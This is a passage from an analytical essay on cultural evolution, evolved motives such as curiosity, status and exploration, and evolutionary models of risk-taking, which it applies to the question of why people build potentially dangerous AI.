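Richerson and Boyd (2020), who support the cultural niche view, argue in *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture* that fairly weak intelligence can produce very sophisticated techniques if many people apply it, generation after generation, to choosing and improving what they inherit. Sometimes reasoning even gets in the way. Bitter manioc, a root crop, contains cyanide, and people make it safe by soaking and toasting it at length. Someone who reasoned that the root was safe as soon as it tasted fine, and cut the process short, could be slowly poisoned, because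 doses too small to taste can still be harmful.

### The wheel experiments

In 2019 Maxime Derex and three colleagues, including Boyd, published an experiment on whether technology can improve without anyone understanding it better. Students in Lille, France, tried to make a wheel roll as fast as possible down a one-metre track. The wheel had four spokes, each with a weight that could slide towards or away from the hub. The wheel's speed depends on how close the weights are to the hub and on whether its centre of mass starts in a position that helps it get moving.

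There were 14 chains of five students. Each student had five attempts, then passed the last two settings and their results to the next student. On the final attempt, the first students' wheels averaged 123.6 metres an hour and the fifth students' averaged 145.7, closing roughly 70% of the gap to the maximum of about 154. After their attempts, the students looked at ten pairs of wheels and predicted which wheel in each pair would be faster. The first students got 4.60 right on average and the fifth got 4.47, so students' understanding of the wheels had not improved along the chains.

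In another 14 chains, each student could also pass on a written theory, but this did not make the wheels noticeably faster. Students who inherited a theory about only one of the two factors understood that factor better and the other worse, probably because they explored fewer settings.

In *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, François Osiurak's team in Lyon suspected a fault in the test. For each pair, students could also answer that there was no difference, which was always wrong. Students who expected each answer to be right about equally often could have lost many points. The team removed the option, wrote longer tests and ran the experiment again. This time, understanding rose along with speed.

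Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024) ran a third version in Gothenburg with 90 participants, described in *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*. Wheel speed rose again. Scores on the original kind of test were unrelated to speed, but the quality of participants' written theories was related to it, and improved over the first four generations. The researchers concluded that the original test was flawed because people were trained to build wheels but tested on comparing pictures of them. They also pointed out that students already know some physics, and that choosing positions for four weights is quite different from inventing a bow.

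The later experiments make it hard to argue that understanding plays no part. But the original result still partly stands, because the students in Lille improved their wheels without getting better at predicting which wheel would win. Even researchers who favour the copying explanation think people use some judgement when deciding what to keep, so much of the disagreement is about how much judgement is needed.

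### General intelligence in other primates

In 2011 Simon Reader, Yfke Hager and Kevin Laland looked for the roots of reasoning and copying in other primates. They used published reports on 62 species to count how often each had been seen inventing a behaviour, learning from others, using a tool, extracting hidden food or deceiving a companion. Species that scored high on one measure tended to score high on the others, even after the researchers corrected for factors such as how much each species had been studied. Species with higher combined scores also tended to have larger brains and do better in laboratory learning tests.

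These results look like evidence of general intelligence. Tooby, Pinker and others who favour the cognitive niche explanation think of the mind as a collection of specialised mechanisms. If they were right, we would expect many primates to be good with tools but bad at learning from each other. The results also make it less likely that copying evolved separately from the rest of intelligence. Because they compare averages for whole species, they don't show how any individual animal thinks.

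Humans seem to be unusually good at learning from others. Esther Herrmann and colleagues reported in 2007 that two-year-old children did about as well as chimpanzees on problems about space, quantity and cause, but much better at learning a solution from someone who showed them. Reader and his co-authors concluded that high general intelligence had evolved at least four times among primates, in capuchins, baboons, macaques and great apes. Only one of those lines went on to build machines, so general intelligence alone can't be enough.

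### How technology gets lost

If technology depends on copying, a group should lose techniques when too few people are left to copy from. Boyd and colleagues describe this happening to the Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland. An epidemic in the 1820s killed many of the older people, whose possessions had to be buried with them. The survivors had no kayaks, fishing spears or bows for about forty years. They remembered these tools but could not work out how to make them. When Inuit from Baffin Island arrived around 1862 and showed them how, the Polar Inuit took up the tools immediately, and their shrinking population grew again.

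Tasmania is a larger and more disputed case. Rising seas cut it off from mainland Australia about 12,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, its few thousand people had one of the simplest toolkits ever recorded. They had no bone tools or fitted clothing and did not eat fish with scales, although their ancestors had made bone tools and caught fish until about 3,500 years ago.

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich, one of the three authors of the cultural niche paper, explained this in 2004 with a simple model. Everyone tries to copy the most skilled person in the population. Most do worse than their teacher, by an amount α that depends on how hard the skill is to learn. But copies vary, by an amount β, and occasionally a learner does better than the teacher. The more learners there are, the better the best of them is likely to be. In a population of N people, average skill changes in each generation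 by

−α + β(0.577 + ln N).

Skill rises only if the second part is larger than the first, which means N must be greater than e^(α/β − 0.577). If α/β is 7, the skill needs about 616 learners to survive. At a ratio of 8, it needs about 1,674. So a population that shrinks or becomes isolated should lose its hardest skills first and may keep the simple ones indefinitely.

Dwight Read, another anthropologist, objected in 2006 that Tasmania's tools may have been adequate. He found that hunter-gatherers generally have more complex toolkits in harsh places where a failed hunt is dangerous, and that population size matters much less. Tasmania is mild, and its people could live on seals, shellfish and land animals. In 2010, Michelle Kline and Boyd found that islands in Oceania with larger populations had more kinds of fishing tools, and more complex ones. But their study covered only ten societies,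 and in 2016 Krist Vaesen and colleagues argued that the evidence as a whole did not support a link between population and complexity. They also doubted that people copy the single best expert.

Archaeologists can't easily tell from an old campsite whether people stopped fishing because they had forgotten how or because they preferred seal. The Polar Inuit are better evidence that useful knowledge can disappear, because they took up their lost tools again as soon as they could get them. However, their population may have fallen partly because of an epidemic, and not only because they lost the tools.

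Experiments and studies of living foragers suggest that the accumulation of technology depends on contact between people as well as on group size. The review *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study of cultural evolution* reports that techniques accumulate more readily with teaching or language, and in groups that are large or only partly connected. Migliano and Vinicius (2022), in *The origins of human cumulative culture*, observe that hunter-gatherers often move between camps and live with many non-relatives, so each person can learn from far more people than one camp holds. If early hominins lived in smaller and more closed groups, that would help explain why their tools changed so little.

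### Why growth came so late

Fossils from Morocco suggest that *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old. Sustained industrial growth began about 250 years ago, so it has been present for only about 0.08% of the species' history.

Climate may explain part of the delay. Richerson, Boyd and Robert Bettinger argued in 2001 that farming was practically impossible during the last ice age because the air held less carbon dioxide and the climate was dry and highly unstable. People in several parts of the world took up farming independently after the climate settled, about 11,600 years ago. This argument does not explain why more than 11,000 years then passed between the first farms and the first factories.

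Richerson and colleagues also describe cultural accumulation as hyper-exponential, which means that its rate of growth keeps rising. The economist Michael Kremer gave a simple version of this in 1993. More people have more ideas, and everyone can use a good idea once somebody has had it. Better technology then feeds more people. If the population's growth rate is proportional to its size, then

dN/dt = kN²,

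where N is population and k is a constant. With ordinary exponential growth, every doubling takes the same time. Here, each doubling takes half as long as the last. Suppose the first doubling took 150,000 of the 300,000 years. The second would take 75,000, and after the tenth there would be only 293 years left. An observer would see almost no change for most of that history and then an explosion, although people had been following the same rule throughout.

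Kremer tested his idea on the lands that rising seas had separated at the end of the ice age. By 1500 their population densities ranked in order of size, with Africa and Eurasia together first, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. The match is impressive, but it involves only a few places, which also differed in climate and in their supply of plants and animals suitable for farming. Taken literally, the equation also predicts an infinite population at a fixed date, but the growth rate of the world's population peaked in the 1960s and then fell as people grew richer and had fewer children. The model also doesn't explain why factories appeared first in Britain when China had a population many times larger.

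### Did natural selection prepare people for growth?

A few economists think the people themselves changed. Oded Galor and Omer Moav proposed in 2002 that some parents inherited a tendency to have fewer children and invest more in each. While most people lived near subsistence, those children earned more and had more surviving children of their own, so the tendency spread. A better-educated population then improved technology faster, until growth took off. Galor and Stelios Michalopoulos made a similar argument in 2012 about entrepreneurial people, who are more willing to take risks. Both papers suggest people with these traits later had fewer surviving children than others did.

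The economic historian Gregory Clark found some evidence, in English wills from around 1600, that the richest men left about twice as many surviving children as the poorest. Many of the rich men's children had to take humbler jobs than their fathers. In *A Farewell to Alms* (2007), Clark suggested that these children spread habits such as patience and hard work down through society, by upbringing or possibly by genes.

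There was enough time for some genetic change. Suppose genes account for 30% of the variation in a trait, and that parents, counted once for each surviving child, are a tenth of a standard deviation above average on it. The next generation's average would rise by 0.3 × 0.1, or 0.03 standard deviations. At that rate, it would rise by 0.63 standard deviations in 21 generations, or about 525 years. If the trait followed a bell curve, the share of people above a given high level would grow from 2.3% to about 8.5%.

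But nobody has measured these quantities in medieval England, and Clark's wills don't show whether wealthy families passed on genes, habits or just money. In 2024 Ali Akbari, David Reich and colleagues reported signs in ancient DNA that, over roughly the last ten thousand years, selection in western Eurasia favoured some genetic variants now associated with more schooling. They warned that nobody knows what those variants did in societies without schools.

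The spread of industry is a bigger problem for the genetic accounts. South Korea went from being one of the world's poorest countries to one of its richest in about two generations, while North Korea, whose people have the same ancestry, stayed poor. Galor might reply that copying an industrial economy is easier than starting one. But then the inherited trait is not necessary for using or improving modern technology. It would explain only the first industrialization, and an explanation of a single event is difficult to test.

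### Ideas and institutions

Joel Mokyr, an economic historian, received half of the 2025 Nobel prize in economics for explaining what lasting economic growth requires. He distinguishes knowing how to do something from knowing why it works. For most of history people had many useful techniques but understood little about why they worked, so inventions appeared and then stopped improving. For example, Edward Jenner could not explain why his smallpox vaccine of 1796 worked, and more than eighty years passed before Louis Pasteur, guided by the germ theory of disease, made a vaccine against anything else.

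Mokyr argues that this changed in Europe in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries. Scholars wrote to each other across borders, published their results and came to believe that knowledge should be useful. Britain also had many skilled craftsmen who could turn a drawing into a working machine. Because Europe was divided into competing states, a thinker who upset one ruler could often move to another. Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who shared the other half of the prize, used a mathematical model to show how growth can continue when firms innovate to take each other's markets.

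Early machines such as the spinning jenny, which required hardly any science, are hard for Mokyr to explain. Another economic historian, Robert Allen, explains Britain's lead more simply. Wages there were high and coal was cheap, so labour-saving machines paid for themselves in Britain when they would not have in France or India. This better explains why British manufacturers bought the first machines than why improvement continued for two more centuries in countries with very different wages.

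Of these explanations, I think Mokyr's is the best account of why growth lasted, and that population growth and a steadier climate explain why it could not have started much earlier. Mokyr's account is partly evolutionary, since he uses ideas from cultural evolution to explain how beliefs about useful knowledge spread, but it does not depend on any change in human biology.

His distinction also helps explain the wheel experiments. People can improve a device for a while by keeping what works, but on Mokyr's account they get much further once they know why it works. AI fits his account awkwardly. Its developers know a lot about how to train models, but Amodei wrote in 2025 that they do not understand how their own creations work, and the models have kept improving anyway. The models still rely on mathematics, chips and text produced by millions of people, so no one person could have built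 them.

None of this determined how people would use the knowledge they accumulated. Health workers used what doctors and scientists had learned about smallpox to eradicate the disease in the 1970s, and the Soviet Union used the same knowledge to grow the virus as a weapon.

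## Is there an evolved motive to invent, and does it move the people who build AI?

Humans might have evolved the ability to invent without much urge to use it. Writers who think an urge also evolved usually mean curiosity, status-seeking, or a desire to explore new territory. None of these is a desire for danger, and each could have spread for its own reasons.

### Curiosity

Curiosity is the desire to know something whether or not the knowledge has an obvious use. It may have evolved because information often proves useful later. Suppose a forager gathers ten baskets of food a day in a familiar valley. The next valley has a one-in-five chance of yielding twenty a day and otherwise yields nothing. A day spent exploring it brings in four baskets on average, six fewer than staying. After that, the forager can use the better valley and gather twelve baskets a day on average, two more than before.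 On average, three such days make up for the six lost baskets.

An animal that enjoys finding things out doesn't need to do this sum. The sum also implies that the young should explore more than the old, because they have longer to use what they learn. The psychologist Alison Gopnik, interviewed in the 2013 National Geographic article *Restless Genes*, thinks human childhood is for this exploration. Human children take about a decade to get from weaning to puberty, compared with three to five years for chimpanzees and gorillas, and children spend much of that decade testing ideas in play.

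Some of the best evidence that brains treat information as a reward comes from monkeys. In 2009 Ethan Bromberg-Martin and Okihide Hikosaka let thirsty monkeys choose whether to see a symbol showing if their next drink would be large or small. Seeing the symbol didn't change the drink, but the monkeys soon chose to see it almost every time. Brain cells that respond to the prospect of water also responded to the prospect of information.

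Curiosity can even outweigh a known harm. In 2016 Christopher Hsee and Bowen Ruan left students waiting in a room with trick pens and told them that some gave an electric shock. Students clicked about three pens when stickers showed which ones gave shocks, and about five when they couldn't tell.

Bored students' willingness to accept a mild shock doesn't show that curiosity would lead people to risk extinction. Humans share this motive with monkeys, so it can't explain why only humans build computers. No one has shown that more curious people left more descendants. The foraging calculation also leaves out the risk that a predator kills the forager in the next valley.

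### Status

Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White argued in 2001 that people defer to anyone who is very good at something useful, partly so that they can stay close and learn. They called the status this deference gives prestige, to distinguish it from dominance, which depends on fear. Prestige brings allies, help and mates, so natural selection could have favored a desire for it.

In 2016 Christopher von Rueden and Adrian Jaeggi combined studies from 33 non-industrial societies and found that men with higher status tended to have more reproductive success. The correlation was 0.19, so status accounted for about 4% of the variation in reproductive success. Selection can act on an effect that small if the trait behind it is heritable. But the studies covered only men, and they measured things like wealth, hunting skill and political influence, not invention.

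A desire for status also leads people to do whatever their neighbours admire. Monks, for example, have earned status by giving up their possessions. In a society that looked down on people who build AI, the same desire would discourage people from building it. So this motive may be strong, but it doesn't explain why anyone would pursue AI in particular unless we also consider what their culture admires.

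### Exploration

Svante Pääbo, the geneticist who led the sequencing of the Neanderthal genome, told National Geographic that modern humans spread around the world in about 50,000 years, which Neanderthals never did in hundreds of thousands of years. "There's a kind of madness to it," he said of people who sailed into the open ocean with no idea what was on the other side.

A dangerous urge to explore would still be an evolutionary advantage if the survivors found empty land and had many children there. Laurent Excoffier and his colleagues found a similar pattern in parish records from Quebec, where settlers began moving up the Saguenay valley in the 1830s. Families at the front of the settlement had 9.1 children on average, compared with 7.9 for families who stayed behind. Their children also tended to marry early, and each pioneer couple left about 20% more offspring altogether. If heritable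 restlessness had sent them there, the trait would have spread quickly.

Cane toads in Australia show that this can happen. The toads at the front of their advance have legs 10% longer than their ancestors had in the 1930s, because the fastest toads reach new ground first and breed with each other. But a simpler explanation for Quebec is that couples could get land on the frontier, so they could afford to marry younger. This would have given them more children even if they were no more restless than their cousins.

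The settlement of the Pacific also fits poorly with a constant urge to explore. People reached the Solomon Islands roughly 40,000 years ago and stopped there for more than 30,000 years. Until then they could usually see the next island before losing sight of the last, but beyond the Solomons they could sail for weeks without seeing land. People set off again after newcomers from Asia arrived about 3,500 years ago. The geneticist Ana Duggan told National Geographic that the newcomers "brought a better boat", a long sailing canoe with outriggers.

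The voyages may not have been so mad either. The archaeologist Geoffrey Irwin has argued that Pacific explorers first sailed against the prevailing wind so that it would carry them home if they found nothing.

### The DRD4 studies

Some researchers have also suspected that a gene called DRD4 influences exploration. It encodes one of the brain's receptors for dopamine, a chemical involved in reward and learning. One stretch of the gene repeats between two and eleven times. Four repeats is the most common version, but about a fifth of people carry a version with seven, known as 7R, which some researchers have linked to restlessness and risk-taking.

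A team led by Chuansheng Chen compared 2,320 people from 39 populations in *Population Migration and the Variation of Dopamine D4 Receptor (DRD4) Allele Frequencies* (1999). Long versions of the DRD4 gene were more common in populations whose ancestors had migrated further, with a correlation of 0.85. They were also more common in nomadic populations than in settled ones, with a correlation of 0.52.

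A correlation of 0.85 is very high for a gene and a behaviour, but the 39 populations are not independent. Each time a small band splits off from a larger group, it takes an unrepresentative sample of genes with it. Through this process, called genetic drift, a variant with no benefit can become steadily more common along a migration route. *Novelty-seeking DRD4 polymorphisms are associated with human migration distance out-of-Africa* (2011) faulted the earlier study for ignoring this, but still found a link after correcting for it, both for 7R and for the version with two repeats. *The biogeographic origins of novelty-seeking traits* (2016) also found a link in a new worldwide dataset. However, *A common copy-number variant within SIRPB1 correlates with human Out-of-Africa migration* reported the same kind of link for a different gene. Both genes may be connected to migration, or correlations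 like these may be easy to find.

Selection leaves traces in DNA. When a variant spreads fast, it carries the neighbouring stretches of DNA along with it, so its carriers look unusually alike in that region. Naka, Nishida and Ohashi (2011), in *No Evidence for Strong Recent Positive Selection Favoring the 7 Repeat Allele*, looked for this pattern around 7R and did not find it. They concluded that drift had probably made the variant common. Their samples also contain an awkward comparison for the migration theory:

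| Sample | 7R | Two repeats and 7R together |
|---|---|---|
| Yoruba, Nigeria | 27% | 31% |
| Utah, European ancestry | 15% | 24% |
| Tokyo | 1% | 17% |
| Beijing | 0% | 14% |

The ancestors of people in Tokyo and Beijing travelled thousands of miles from Africa, while the ancestors of the Yoruba stayed there. Four samples can't overturn a pattern across 39 populations, but they show that it has large exceptions.

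Taub and Page (2016), in *Molecular Signatures of Natural Selection for Polymorphic Genes*, reviewed 16 genome-wide searches for signs of selection. Only one found signs of selection on DRD4, and only among the Biaka of central Africa. Weak selection is still possible, because the better of Naka and colleagues' two main tests had less than a 30% chance of detecting an advantage of 0.5% per generation. In the simple model used earlier for a hypothetical AI-building gene, that advantage would take a variant from 1% of the population to 99% in about 46,000 years, which is less than the time since humans left Africa.

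It isn't even clear that 7R makes people more adventurous. *A meta-analysis of the association between DRD4 polymorphism and novelty seeking* (2002) combined 20 studies of 3,907 people and found an average difference close to zero (0.06 standard deviations). *Association of the dopamine D4 receptor (DRD4) gene and approach-related personality traits* (2008) also found no link between the repeats and such traits, along with signs that positive results had been more likely to be published. It did find that another variant of the gene might explain up to 3% of the differences between people in these traits, if the effect was real.

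Kenneth Kidd, who helped discover 7R, told National Geographic that nobody can reduce human exploration to a single gene. Twin studies suggest that many genes together influence how open people are to new experiences. But this doesn't show that selection favoured openness. Strong selection in one direction tends to use up heritable differences, and people still differ a great deal in openness.

### What builders have said about their reasons

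J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, gave the best-known description of a scientist's temptation at the hearing that ended his security clearance. "When you see something that is technically sweet, you go ahead and do it," he said. He added that you argue about what to do with it afterwards. The remark is in the hearing record, the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission's *In the matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, and the contents page of the Cornell University Press edition dates it to 13 April 1954.

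Oppenheimer was explaining his change of mind about the hydrogen bomb. In 1949 he had chaired a committee that advised against a crash programme to build one, partly on moral grounds. Nobody had a workable design until Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found one in 1951, and Oppenheimer's opposition then faded. This is good evidence that an elegant solution can weaken a moral objection. But by then the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb and President Truman had ordered work on the hydrogen bomb, so curiosity was not Oppenheimer's only motive.

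Joseph Rotblat, a physicist, left the atomic bomb project in 1944 when he learned that Germany had given up on its own bomb. He wrote about why his colleagues had stayed. The reason they gave most often was scientific curiosity about whether their calculations were right. Others hoped the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan, and some worried about their careers. Rotblat published this account forty years later, but he had worked with these scientists and heard their reasons himself.

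Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make modern AI possible, echoed Oppenheimer in a 2015 exchange with the philosopher Nick Bostrom. New Savanna (2015), a blog, reproduced the exchange from a New Yorker profile of Bostrom. When Hinton said he thought political systems would use AI to terrorise people, Bostrom asked why he was doing the research. Hinton replied that he could give the usual arguments, "but the truth is that the prospect of discovery is too sweet."

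Hinton had also just said that he didn't expect AI before 2070, so the danger seemed much further away than the discovery. He left Google in 2023, after deciding that AI might overtake people much sooner, and began to warn the public. This suggests that curiosity can give way when the danger seems near, although he had already made the discovery by then.

These remarks are a poor sample because they became famous for their candor, while remarks about ordinary motives such as good pay are rarely quoted. In 2017, Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute took a more systematic approach, searching public sources for projects trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can think across as wide a range of subjects as humans can. He found 45 projects in 30 countries. Their most common stated goals were to benefit humanity and to advance knowledge.

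In a 2020 update, McKenna Fitzgerald, Aaron Boddy and Baum found 72 active projects in 37 countries, more than in the earlier survey, partly because they had better ways of searching. More of the projects were in private companies than before, fewer listed knowledge as their main goal, and more listed benefiting humanity. So curiosity became less prominent as a stated goal as companies ran more of the projects. But stated goals are partly advertising, and they describe organisations rather than the people in them, so a project meant to benefit humanity may employ people who mainly like solving puzzles.

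In a larger survey in 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers what they expected to happen. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. So many researchers, as well as chief executives, take the danger seriously. Grace and colleagues did not ask the researchers why they did the work, so the survey doesn't show whether they carry on out of curiosity, for the money, or because they think the benefits are worth the risk.

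### Yudkowsky and Soares on why builders continue

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superhuman AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. In an online supplement, *Making Sense of the Death Race*, they explain why anyone would build it anyway, but they don't mention an evolved drive to invent.

Yudkowsky and Soares start with incentives. An engineer who thinks someone else will build AI anyway can take the job, earn a salary of six or seven figures and enjoy the respect of important people, without making disaster much more likely. They think this explanation is partly true but too neat, and they put more weight on several ordinary habits of mind.

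One reason is that people get used to risk. Engineers aim to build bridges with less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over fifty years, while AI researchers casually trade estimates of the chance of catastrophe that tend to be 10% or more. Anaesthetists similarly accepted a death rate over a hundred times today's for more than two decades, because it looked low compared with that of surgery. Yudkowsky and Soares also blame excessive optimism and the appeal of a beautiful idea that is hard to test.

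They also suspect that many builders don't quite believe their own warnings. They quote one founder's quip that AI would most likely end the world, "but in the meantime, there will be great companies", and argue that someone who was really picturing the deaths of his friends would not talk like that. Elon Musk sounded just as relaxed in 2025 when he said that AI would probably be good, but that even if it wasn't, "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen."

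Much of this is guesswork about other people's minds, as Yudkowsky and Soares admit. People also joke about things that terrify them. But Yudkowsky and Soares's account has an advantage over the evolutionary ones because it relies on factors that differ between AI and bridge-building, such as pay, professional standards and experience of failure. Bridge engineers are presumably just as curious and fond of praise as AI researchers. Evolution might explain why people enjoy praise or get used to danger, but not why one profession has strict safety standards and another doesn't.

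### Who becomes a builder

Yudkowsky and Soares also claim that the people who really understood the threat didn't start AI companies, so the companies were started by people who had convinced themselves it would be fine. The claim is hard to test as stated, because they could treat founding a company as proof that the founder hadn't understood. Shortly before he co-founded OpenAI, for example, Sam Altman said superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence.

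But selection can leave an AI company staffed mostly by people who think the danger is small, whatever its founders understood. Suppose 1,000 people have the skills to build advanced AI, and 200 of them think the danger is small while 800 think it is large. If one in ten of the first group and one in a hundred of the second take jobs at an AI company, it gets 20 people from the first group and 8 from the second. Those who think the danger is small were 20% of the original 1,000 but are 71% of the staff. If half of the worried employees then resign, the figure rises to 83%. The same arithmetic applies to people who find the work thrilling.

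A survey the Pew Research Center published in 2025 found the kind of gap that self-selection would produce. Among American AI experts, 47% were more excited than concerned about the growing use of AI in daily life, compared with 11% of American adults. Self-selection may not explain the whole gap, because the experts may also know more about AI or have grown fonder of it by working on it. It can also work in the opposite direction, since some people join AI companies because they are worried and want to make the systems safer.

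It is therefore misleading to speak of "humanity's drive" to build AI. Even if 80,000 people worked on the most advanced models, they would be only one in 100,000 people, and not a random sample. We can infer little from their motives about what most people want, just as we can't conclude from mountaineers' motives that most people want to climb Everest.

A defender of the evolutionary account could reply that not everyone needs to be an explorer. If evolution left people with a wide range of curiosity and ambition, a large population will always contain some who are extremely curious and ambitious, and modern companies are very good at finding and paying them. This is more plausible than a universal drive, but it makes companies a large part of the explanation, since they decide whether an unusually curious person spends a career on AI or on another subject.

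Another reply is that the builders could not do this alone. Investors supply the money, employers create the jobs, and hundreds of millions of people use the products. Responsibility certainly extends beyond a few laboratories. But someone who pays for help with a spreadsheet, or whose pension fund holds shares in a chip company, does not necessarily want anyone to build a superhuman mind. These people want convenience and a decent return, much like the buyers in Butler's letter who only wanted a better watch.

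## Did evolution make people willing to take catastrophic risks?

Biologists and economists have found that whether natural selection favours gambling depends on whether people win and lose separately or all at once. This matters for the popular story that people build dangerous things because they inherited a willingness to gamble from bold ancestors, who took the best land and the best mates.

### Independent and shared gambles

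In a hypothetical population, each individual reproduces alone and offspring inherit their parent's type. A steady individual always leaves two offspring. A gambler leaves either six or none with equal probability, for an average of three.

If the gambles are independent, as when each forager tries a different unfamiliar mushroom, about half the gamblers in every generation leave no offspring and the other half leave six each. The number of gamblers triples each generation, while the number of steady individuals only doubles. After ten generations, each original gambler has an average of 59,049 descendants and each original steady individual has 1,024, so gamblers eventually make up most of the population.

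Now suppose all the gamblers eat the same kind of mushroom, so that they all succeed or all fail together. A single bad generation then wipes out the gamblers, and their chance of getting through ten generations is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. In that one case each original gambler has about 60 million descendants, which keeps the average at 59,049, but in the other 1,023 cases no gamblers are left.

A shared gamble can be a losing strategy even if it never kills off all the gamblers. Suppose gamblers leave five offspring each in good generations and an average of half an offspring in bad ones, while the steady type always leaves two. The gamblers have the higher mean, 2.75, but a good generation followed by a bad one multiplies their numbers by only 5 × ½ = 2.5, while the steady type multiplies by 2 × 2 = 4.

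In general, selection depends on the average outcome when risks are independent and on the average logarithm of the outcomes when risks are shared, a rule Heller and Nehama trace to work from 1969 onwards. Since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, a repeated shared gamble with any chance of total loss is worse than any steady alternative that keeps the lineage going.

The economist Arthur Robson showed in *A biological basis for expected and non-expected utility* (1996) that in a changing environment, selection favours individuals who are less averse to independent risks than to risks that strike everyone together. It can even favour choices that look foolish for the person making them. Suppose one type of individual takes a shared gamble on six offspring or none, and another type takes an independent gamble on five or none, both at even odds. The shared gamble gives each individual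 more offspring on average, but the type that takes it soon dies out because a single loss leaves all its members without offspring. The type that takes the independent gamble grows by a factor of 2.5 each generation.

If this kind of selection shaped human feelings about danger, people should dislike a shared risk, such as a 10% chance that AI kills everyone, more than a 10% chance of dying alone. The story about bold ancestors implies the opposite. Hanson (1997), in *Evolved Preferences*, suggested that such selection might explain why people worry so much less about car accidents and heart attacks than about war, plague and ecological collapse. The difference might also arise because drivers feel in control of their cars and newspapers give more space to wars than to heart attacks.

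*On the biological foundation of risk preferences*, a later refinement of Robson's result, separates two kinds of shared risk: environmental changes that alter birth and death rates, and disasters that suddenly cut the population. It supports extra wariness only about the disasters. In the mushroom example, caution spreads because the shared failure kills the gamblers and spares the steady type. A disaster that killed both types would leave nobody for selection to favour. Robson's result therefore gives reason to expect wariness about things like moving the whole band across a flooded river at once, but not an instinct against extinction itself.

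### Contests in which only the best result counts

Gambling looks more attractive when second place is worth nothing. Dekel and Scotchmer (1999), in *On the Evolution of Attitudes towards Risk in Winner-Take-All Games*, studied contests in which each member of a group draws a result from a lottery and only the one with the highest result has offspring. Some animals come close to this. In one study they cite, fewer than one in ten male elephant seals ever bred.

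In small groups, such contests don't always favour gamblers. Suppose two males compete and one always scores 1. If his rival scores 1.5 two-thirds of the time and 0 otherwise, the rival wins two contests in three. If the rival instead scores 2.5 one-third of the time and 0.25 otherwise, the steady male wins two in three. Both gambles have an average score of 1, but the second is riskier.

In large groups the second gamble does well. One such gambler among nine steady males wins a third of the time, although an equal share would be a tenth. A steady male among nine such gamblers wins only if all nine score badly, which happens less than 3% of the time. Dekel and Scotchmer proved that when many large groups compete separately, selection favours whichever lottery gives the better chance of the very highest results. The severity of the bad results doesn't matter, because a male who narrowly loses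 has no more offspring than one who loses badly.

The result is even weaker if the whole population competes in a single contest. With thousands of competitors, someone will almost always reach the top score, so selection barely favors one lottery over another with the same top score. Risk-taking is then sure to spread only if it can produce outcomes that caution can't produce at all.

Margo Wilson and Martin Daly had applied similar reasoning to people in 1985. Men can father many more children than women can bear, so their reproductive success has varied more and they have had more to gain from winning a contest for status. Wilson and Daly predicted that dangerous competition would be most common among young men with poor prospects. They found that the killers and victims in Detroit's 1972 killings were disproportionately young, male, unmarried and unemployed. Many of the disputes were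 about status, and some began with little more than an insult. Wilson and Daly called this pattern the young male syndrome.

The heads of the leading AI companies are mostly men, and they compete, but they are not young men with poor prospects. In 2026 Sam Altman turned 41 and Demis Hassabis turned 50, and both were already rich and famous. On Wilson and Daly's account, such men should have become more careful because they have a lot to lose. The killings Wilson and Daly studied also fit a less evolutionary explanation, which is that unemployed young men spend more time on the street together.

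An AI race matches the contest model in some respects. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, a summary of the Oxford philosopher's views, says that a company that starts a year behind will stay about a year behind if progress is steady, but that the winner might take everything if AI systems begin to improve themselves and progress speeds up sharply. The first company to reach that point could then gain the equivalent of many years. A company that expects such a jump has reason to prefer long shots. So far, though, several companies have sold competing models, and runners-up have raised billions of dollars.

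The number of serious competitors is also small, and Dekel and Scotchmer found no general advantage for risk-taking in small groups. More importantly, a gambler in their model who gets a bad result harms only himself, while a bad result with AI may kill everyone, including people who never competed.

### Overconfidence

People may also take risks because they overestimate their own chances, rather than because they enjoy risk. In *The Evolution of Overconfidence* (2009, published in *Nature* in 2011), Johnson and Fowler asked how such a mistake could survive natural selection. In their model, two individuals want the same resource, worth r. If only one claims it, that one gets it without a fight. If both claim it, they fight, each bears a cost c, and the stronger gets the resource. If neither claims it, neither gains anything.

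Two individuals compete for a resource, and each claims it if it believes it is the stronger. Each sees its rival's strength with some error and may also misjudge its own. A weaker individual that overestimates itself can benefit from claiming the resource if the stronger one sometimes backs off by mistake. Suppose the resource is worth 3 and the weaker individual loses 1 if its rival fights. Claiming then benefits it on average as long as the rival backs off more than a quarter of the time. If the resource is worth 1 and the weaker individual loses 3 in a fight, the rival has to back off more than three-quarters of the time.

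In the simplest version, each individual overestimates or underestimates its rival by a fixed amount. Overconfidence then takes over the population whenever r/c, the value of the prize divided by the cost of a fight, is greater than 3/2. Below 1/3, underconfidence can take over. Between those values, the population can settle into a mixture of the two, or stay unbiased if the errors are small enough. When errors follow a bell curve, overconfidence takes over above a ratio of about 0.7, so it can spread even when a fight costs somewhat more than the prize is worth. If winners bear only a fifth of the losers' cost, the threshold falls to 0.45.

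The bias also grows with uncertainty. Johnson and Fowler therefore expected overconfidence to be especially common where people understand the situation badly, and their examples included new and complex technologies. They added that people may keep an old tendency to overconfidence even where fights have become much more harmful, which would be a case of mismatch.

Experimental evidence suggests that overconfidence draws people into contests. In 1999 Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo let students choose whether to enter a market in which the best performers made money and the rest lost it. More students entered when the ranking depended on skill than when it depended on chance. This difference was largest among students who had volunteered knowing that skill would matter, apparently because they forgot that their rivals had volunteered for the same reason. AI founders are in much the same position,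 since their competitors also thought they were good enough to start an AI company.

Even so, this kind of overconfidence is about beating rivals, not about whether winning is safe. A founder could be too sure of winning the race to build AI and still be realistic about its danger. The two judgments are linked when founders believe that their own company will be more careful than its rivals. Dario Amodei's case for building AI depends partly on that belief, and overconfident people would hold it more often than the facts justify. But at least one company presumably is the most careful, and its head would believe this even without bias.

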